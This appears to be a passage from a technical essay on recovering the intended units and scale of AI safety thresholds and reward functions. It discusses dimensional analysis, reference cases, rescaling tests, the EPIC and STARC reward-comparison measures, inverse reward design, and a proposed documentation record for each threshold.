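Once the evaluator has listed the possible readings, dimensional analysis can eliminate those that don't fit the formulas in which the number appears. A dimension is a basic kind of physical quantity, such as length, mass or time. McKeever (2022), in *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities*, writes other quantities as lists of powers of these dimensions. Velocity is (1, 0, −1), which gives the powers of length, mass and time in that order. Two quantities can be equal, or be meaningfully added, only if all their powers match. Multiplying two quantities adds their powers.

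By hand, an evaluator can treat incidents, actions and tasks as units as well, and cancel them:

$$0.01\ \frac{\text{incidents}}{\text{action}}\times 1{,}000\ \frac{\text{actions}}{\text{task}}\times 200\ \frac{\text{tasks}}{\text{day}}=2{,}000\ \frac{\text{incidents}}{\text{day}}$$

Calculations that use a limit can reveal its intended unit. For example, a policy might set a limit of 0.01 without saying whether it applies per task or per action, for a system that performs 200 tasks a day with 1,000 actions in each. If a spreadsheet behind the policy multiplies 0.01 by 200 to get a daily allowance, its author must have treated the limit as per task, because a per-action limit would also have to be multiplied by 1,000.

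Some programming languages and libraries do this checking automatically, usually before the program runs, but several kinds of error get past them. The simplest is mixing different units of the same dimension. In another ArduPilot bug, the program subtracted a distance in metres from a distance in centimetres, so a drone could fail to detect that it would pass too close to an obstacle. Both numbers are lengths, so only tools that track units as well as dimensions catch the error.

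Counts are harder to check because incidents, actions and tasks have no physical dimension. A rate per action and a rate per task are both (0, 0, 0) in McKeever's notation, and rates per day and per year are both (0, 0, −1). A checker would reject a comparison between a yearly limit and a rate per task, and would convert days to years correctly. But it would accept a rate per action in place of a rate per task, and would add a probability to a percentage of users.

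According to *The role of unit systems* (2019), when no unit identifies a quantity, people need to describe it more clearly in words. Reforming the metric system would not remove this need, because *Angles in the SI* (2021) proposes a separate dimension for angles but leaves ratios and counts without one.

*Angles in the SI* also warns that dimensional analysis can't be expected to work once someone has set a constant with a dimension to 1. Designers of reward functions do this often. For example, "kilometres minus crashes" has unstated weights of one point per kilometre and one point per crash. If the programmer has declared both terms as plain numbers, a unit checker will accept the formula whether distance is in kilometres, metres or miles.

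Two different quantities can also have the same dimension and units of the same size. Torque (turning force) and work are both force times distance, so a converter that checks only dimensions will convert newton-metres of torque into joules of work. Confusing the gray and the sievert, which both measure radiation in joules per kilogram, is more dangerous. The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs, while the sievert also reflects how harmful that type of radiation is, so one gray of neutrons can correspond to 20 sieverts. According to mp-units, the library Boost.Units lets a programmer assign one to the other, while another library, Au, leaves out the sievert to prevent confusion.

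International standards sort quantities into kinds. Under ISO's rules, which mp-units' *Systems of Quantities* summarizes, one can add, subtract or compare two quantities only if they are of the same kind, and having the same dimension isn't enough. *A Theory of Conversion Relations for Prefixed Units of Measure* (2022) objects that the standards call the division into kinds partly arbitrary and don't give rules for how kinds relate to units. A programmer therefore has to decide which quantities to keep apart.

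The mp-units library lets programmers declare their own kinds of quantity, including kinds of count. One example from its users is in hydraulic engineering, where people express pressure as the height of a column of liquid. Two metres of mercury exert as much pressure as 27.2 metres of water, so a programmer can declare the two heights as separate kinds and require a conversion that uses the liquid's density. An AI developer could do the same with incidents per action and incidents per task, and require the number of actions per task for any conversion. A program that compared the two directly would then fail to compile.

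McKeever's method attaches names such as "torque" to quantities and allows two named quantities to be added only when their names match. Multiplication removes the name because the product is a new quantity, so he confines it to functions that declare what they return. An unnamed quantity can be added to a named one of the same dimension, and the result takes the name. The method would therefore accept a bare 0.01 wherever the program expected a dimensionless quantity, whatever that quantity's name.

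Few developers use these tools. Taylor and colleagues report that unit errors account for over 10% of bugs in drone software, and that over 30% of those cause crashes, yet popular open-source drone software uses no unit libraries. McKeever cites interviews in which scientific programmers found them cumbersome, slow and costly to adopt. The C++ proposal *Quantities and units library* describes a common framework that would check units and kinds of quantity, and would distinguish positions on a scale, such as temperatures, from differences between them.

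Even then, a compiler can't check the meaning of numbers that arrive in a file. mp-units presents the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter as an error that such a library would have caught before the program ran, but this is true only if the program that wrote the thruster file had required its values to be in newton-seconds. JPL's software could not determine the unit from the numbers in the file.

### Reference cases

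The evaluator applies every reading on the list to a reference case, one whose correct classification the evaluator already knows, and discards the readings that get it wrong. This method also works for pure numbers, because it relies on how each reading classifies the case rather than on dimensions.

Suppose the company's records describe two earlier versions of the agent with the same workload. One averaged three incidents a day for a month, and the policy's author suspended it for exceeding the limit. The other averaged one a day, and the author approved it.

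| Reading | Limit per day | Three a day (suspended) | One a day (approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per action | 2,000 | Within limit (wrong) | Within limit |
| 0.01% per action | 20 | Within limit (wrong) | Within limit |
| 0.01 per task | 2 | Over limit | Within limit |
| 0.01% per task | 0.02 | Over limit | Over limit (wrong) |
| 0.01 per day | 0.01 | Over limit | Over limit (wrong) |
| 0.01 per year | 0.00003 | Over limit | Over limit (wrong) |

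Only the per-task reading classifies both cases correctly. The cases are useful because they fall between the listed limits. Every reading would put an agent with 5,000 incidents a day over the limit and an agent with none within it, so neither agent would help rule out a reading.

The cases also need enough data. If incidents occur independently at an average of two a day, about a third of days will have three or more. A single day with three incidents is therefore poor evidence that an agent exceeds an average limit of two a day. Over 30 days, an average of three a day means 90 incidents when the limit allows 60, and an agent within the limit would rarely reach 90 by chance.

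Evaluators can't use reference cases to choose between readings that agree on all of them. If every task on record took 1,000 actions, a limit of 0.01 incidents per task is indistinguishable from a limit of 0.01 incidents per 1,000 actions. If a later agent takes 5,000 actions per task, the second reading allows five times as many incidents per task as the first. Likewise, 0.01 could limit the average number of incidents per task or the share of tasks with any incident. The two are nearly the same when incidents are rare and isolated. But if one task in 200 causes ten incidents and the rest cause none, the average is 0.05, which is over the limit, and the share is 0.005, which is within it.

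The method also depends on the known answers being right. If the author approved the quieter agent against their own policy, the test will eliminate the correct reading. When every reading fails, the evaluator may have missed one, somebody may have misjudged a case, or the author may have chosen a bad number. Only a bad number is a reason to change the threshold.

Taylor and colleagues automated a version of this method. Their tool, SA4U, runs the drone's software in a simulator that tracks the drone's true position, speed and altitude in stated units. If a variable always stays close to the true altitude in metres, the tool infers that the variable is in metres. If the variable is always a fixed multiple of the true value, the tool adjusts the unit to match. It then searches the code for places that mix units. It found 14 previously unnoticed errors in ArduPilot and another drone program,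 PX4.

SA4U would need a different approach for a threshold such as 0.01. To avoid accidental matches, it ignores constants below 10 and variables that the program writes only once, and most thresholds fall into both categories. The tool would have to infer the unit of the measured rate and then trace that rate to the line of code that compares it with the limit.

Knox and colleagues did a related check on driving rewards by calculating indifference points, which can be used to test an exchange rate against a level of risk that people are known to reject.

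### Rescaling tests

Without recorded decisions, an evaluator can still change the unit and see how the program responds. The decisions should stay the same if every quantity is converted together, but those near the limit should change if only one quantity is converted. The table applies this test to the two earlier agents, switching from incidents per task to incidents per 100 tasks.

| What the evaluator converts | Measured rates | Limit | Decisions |
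|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.01 | Approve, suspend |
| The rates and the limit | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | Approve, suspend |
| Only the rates | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.01 | Suspend both |
| Only the limit | 0.005 and 0.015 | 1 | Approve both |

If the decisions change when the evaluator converts everything, some part of the program is still using the old unit. For example, a warning elsewhere in the code may trigger at a fixed rate of 0.008. If the decisions don't change after a partial conversion, the program may be ignoring the limit, or the cases may be too far from the limit for the conversion to affect them.

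A program that consistently uses the wrong denominator can pass the full conversion. Suppose it divides incidents by actions when the author meant tasks. The two agents' rates are then 0.000005 and 0.000015, and the program approves both agents before and after the conversion. It also approves both after the partial conversion, because multiplying only the rates by 100 still leaves them far below the limit of 0.01. This should prompt an evaluator to ask why the rates are so far below the limit. But very safe agents would produce the same result under the right denominator, so the test can't prove that the unit is wrong.

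An evaluator can also test rewards by multiplying all of them, and any penalty weight measured in reward points, by 100. The best policy should stay the same. This test works better on a small problem with an exact solution, because retraining a large model adds random variation.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a planning method that fails a test of this kind when someone moves the zero point. Any of several candidate reward functions could be right, so the agent picks the action with the best worst case across them. If action A is worth 5 under one candidate and 2 under another, and action B is worth 1 and 3, the agent chooses A, because A's worst case is 2 and B's is 1. Subtracting 1 from both actions' values under the first candidate and 3 from both under the second doesn't change either candidate's ranking. But A is then worth 4 and −1,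 and B is worth 0 under both, so the agent switches to B.

The researchers solved this by measuring each reward relative to a common reference point. They compared three reference points, and the average behaviour in the training environment worked best. The choice matters because it determines what the agent treats as normal.

### Comparing standardized reward functions

In a benchmark, evaluators often have a trusted reward function to compare with a learned one. Measuring the numerical difference between the two doesn't work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that scaling up a reward function can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward function is also close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

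Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, developed a better measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes the differences that don't matter before comparing the rest. It begins with potential shaping, the bonuses that an agent gains on entering a state and gives back on leaving it. If $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, the standardized reward is

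$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn at random. To see that this removes shaping, add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to every reward, and let $m$ be the average of $\Phi$ over the random states. The four terms then change by

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma m-\Phi(s')\big]-\big[\gamma m-\Phi(s)\big]-\gamma\big[\gamma m-m\big]=0$$

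Everything cancels, so two reward functions that differ only by shaping have the same standardized form. EPIC then draws a sample of transitions, calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardized rewards, and converts it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying one set of numbers by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so this last step removes differences in scale.

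Suppose the intended reward gives 1 point for an action that makes progress and subtracts 1 for an incident. In the sample, half the actions make progress, and whether an action causes an incident is independent of whether it makes progress. The table shows the EPIC distance for various errors in the written reward.

| Error | Share of sampled actions with an incident | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
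| Every reward is 100 times too large | Any | 0 |
| Only the incident penalty is 100 times too large | Half | 0.38 |
| Only the incident penalty is 100 times too large | One in a million | 0.10 |
| Every sign is reversed | Any | 1 |

EPIC is therefore good at detecting a reversed sign. It can also detect an error in one term, though the error's apparent size depends on the sample of transitions. Gleave and colleagues recommend a sample that covers all plausible transitions, and in their experiments EPIC gave similar results for a range of samples. If a harm is rare, an evaluator may need to deliberately include incidents in the sample.

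STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures with stronger guarantees. It removes shaping and also differences in how a reward is divided among the possible results of a chance event. It then divides the standardized reward $c(R)$ by a measure of its size, $n$, before taking a distance. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $k$ has no effect:

$$\frac{c(kR)}{n(c(kR))}=\frac{k\,c(R)}{k\,n(c(R))}=\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))}$$

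Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on an agent's worst-case loss from optimizing one reward function instead of the other. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC.

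Distances between reward functions can be hard to interpret. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with an equivalent version of itself. The true distance was 0, but their estimate from samples was 0.90. When they compared the reward function with its exact opposite, the estimate was 1.71. The estimates still ranked several reward functions in the expected order, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would think the two equivalent functions were very different. An evaluator should first measure the distance between two reward functions known to be equivalent, so that other distances can be compared with it.

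Neither measure can detect an error that multiplies every reward by the same positive factor. Skalse and Abate proved that rewards differing only by such a factor rank policies identically, so any distance that is zero whenever the rankings agree must ignore overall scale. This is harmless if the agent only maximizes the total, but it matters if the developer has also written "stop the agent if its total falls below −5" and the rewards turn out to be in hundredths of a point rather than points. The distance from the intended reward function is still 0, but the agent stops after a hundredth of the intended loss.

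When two reward functions have a distance of zero, an evaluator can recover the missing factor between them from the ratio of the standard deviations of their standardized rewards. This takes one extra line of code but still requires a trusted reward function, and Gleave and colleagues note that such functions are rare outside benchmarks. They suggest checking whether reward models trained in different ways agree, but models trained on the same mislabelled data would also agree.

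### Inferring what the designer meant

When there is no trusted reward function, an evaluator can treat the written one as evidence about what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design. They assume that a designer tries out a reward function in a training environment and tends to choose one that produces good behaviour there. The probability that a designer who wants the weights $w^*$ will write down the weights $\tilde w$ is

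$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\xi$ is a course of action an agent with the written weights would take there, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts its features, such as steps on grass. The expression in square brackets is how much the designer would truly like the resulting behaviour, and $\beta$ is how reliably she chooses well. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intention.

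In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava because the training environment has none. A robot that took the written reward literally might walk through lava. With inverse reward design, the robot recognizes that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence of whether lava is good or bad. If the robot also plans for the worst case, it avoids the lava.

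Whether this could correct a wrong unit depends on whether the error shows in training. Suppose a designer values a completed task at 1 point and wants to deduct 100 points per incident. She writes −1, thinking the program counts penalties in hundreds of points. A shortcut lets the agent complete 10 more tasks but causes one incident. The shortcut is worth 10 − 1 = 9 under the written reward and 10 − 100 = −90 under the intended one. Suppose also that −1 and −100 are the only possible penalties, that they are equally likely beforehand, that the agent always takes the better option, and that $\beta$ is 0.1.

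If the training environment contains no shortcut, both penalties lead to the same behaviour, and the method assigns a 50% probability that the designer meant −100. A cautious agent would still avoid a shortcut when it first met one, even though the method doesn't recover the right unit.

If the training environment does contain the shortcut, the agent takes it. A designer who wanted the agent to do so would write −1 with a probability of $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9}+1)$, or 71%, compared with $e^{-9}/(e^{-9}+1)$, or 0.012%, for a designer who wanted to deduct 100 points. The method therefore gives a 99.98% probability that the designer meant −1. It assumes that she was satisfied with the agent's behavior in training, so if she wrote −1 by mistake, it counts the resulting behavior as evidence that she meant it.

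An evaluator could also account for mistakes by the designer. If 1% of designers write a number 100 times too small regardless of what happens in training, the chance that this one meant −100 rises from 0.02% to 1.4%. That is still small, but it may justify asking the designer when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors of this kind to future work.

The method can't detect an error in overall scale either. The formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and $w^*$, so a careful designer with small rewards looks the same as a careless one with large rewards.

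Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their approach with the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red assumes that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so. An evaluator can reason about the incident limit in the same way. If its author knew that the company's agents caused one to three incidents a day, a limit of 2,000 a day would have been pointless, and a limit of one a century would have shut down every agent immediately. That favours the per-task reading. The argument is much weaker if the author wrote the policy before any agent had run, or meant the limit only as an emergency stop.

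### Asking the author

Asking is often the quickest way to settle a unit, but the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators asked too late. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the system asks people about the situations where its estimate of the reward is least certain.

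The best question to ask the author is about a case on which the readings disagree. If the evaluator asks what 0.01 means, the author may reply "one percent", which doesn't specify the denominator. A better question is "If an agent doing 200 tasks a day averages one incident a day, is it over the limit?" Either answer eliminates half of the six readings on the list. If the author says no, the evaluator can ask about ten incidents a day, and a yes then leaves only the per-task reading. Two or three questions are enough to identify any of the six if each question divides the remaining readings as evenly as possible.

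Such questions should use whole numbers of events, since the author may already have mixed up the rates. They should also include a case with unusually long tasks, to distinguish "per task" from "per 1,000 actions".

Authors can't always say which unit or scale they intended. Some never considered the case, and others give the limit they would choose today instead of the one they meant. The new limit may improve the policy, but the evaluator should record it as a new threshold. A law may have no single author to ask. Legislators who voted for the same number may have read it differently, and a regulator or a court has to settle on one reading.

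### A record for each threshold

Most of this work would be unnecessary if authors published a short record with each threshold. The record for the incident limit might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Actions that damage something outside the agent's task |
| Number and unit | 0.01 incidents per task (1 in 100, not 0.01%) |
| Denominator | All tasks started, including abandoned ones |
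| Scale and direction | A count from zero; lower is better, and anything above 0.01 is over the limit |
| Procedure | Staff review every logged action that a monitor flags, and average the results over 30 days |
| Conversions | Two a day at 200 tasks a day; 10 per million actions at 1,000 actions per task |
| Reference cases | One a day for a month is within the limit; three a day is over it |
| Source | The policy's version and date, and a person to ask |

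The conversions and reference cases deliberately repeat information from the other entries. If somebody gets the denominator wrong, the entries will contradict each other, and a reader can notice the mistake without knowing what the author intended.

The ISO and JCGM definitions call for a description of the quantity, a reference such as a unit, and a procedure. Standards also reserve some unit names for one kind of quantity. In the text quoted by *std::quantity as a numeric type*, "per second" is called hertz for frequencies and becquerel for radioactivity, so a reader can tell from the name alone which of the two a number measures. AI has a few units like this, such as bits per byte for prediction loss, but no equivalent for incidents per task.

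Guidance on AI is most detailed for training compute. In 2025 Casper and colleagues knew of only two public sets of guidelines for counting it, one from industry and a draft from the European Commission. The Commission's guidelines cover most of the record's entries for one threshold. The itemized reports that Casper and colleagues propose would add each activity's purpose, the calculation behind its compute and cost, and the reasons for any estimates and exemptions. A reader could reconstruct the unit from the calculation even if the developer labelled the result badly. Their list doesn't include reference cases, which would be easy to add.

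A common objection to exact definitions is that developers can game them. A developer who knows that the limit is 0.01 incidents per task can split each task in two. An agent with three incidents in 200 tasks a day has a rate of 0.015, which is over the limit. After the split, it has three incidents in 400 tasks, a rate of 0.0075, and passes without being any safer. Casper and colleagues accept that developers will find creative ways to lower a count, and quote the economist Jón Danielsson's remark that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes".

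They reply that ambiguity makes gaming easier. A developer given 0.01 with no unit can choose the per-action reading and claim an allowance of 2,000 incidents a day without splitting any tasks. With an exact definition, the developer has to change something that an auditor can see. In this case, splitting tasks would cut the average task from 1,000 actions to 500, which would contradict the conversions in the record.

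Developers can still game an exact threshold. Casper and colleagues want regulators to update thresholds regularly and to pair the compute threshold with a cost threshold. The incident policy could likewise add a limit of two incidents a day, which a developer could not evade by splitting tasks. The developer might instead spread the work over several agents, so the record would also have to specify whether the daily limit applies to each agent or to the whole company.
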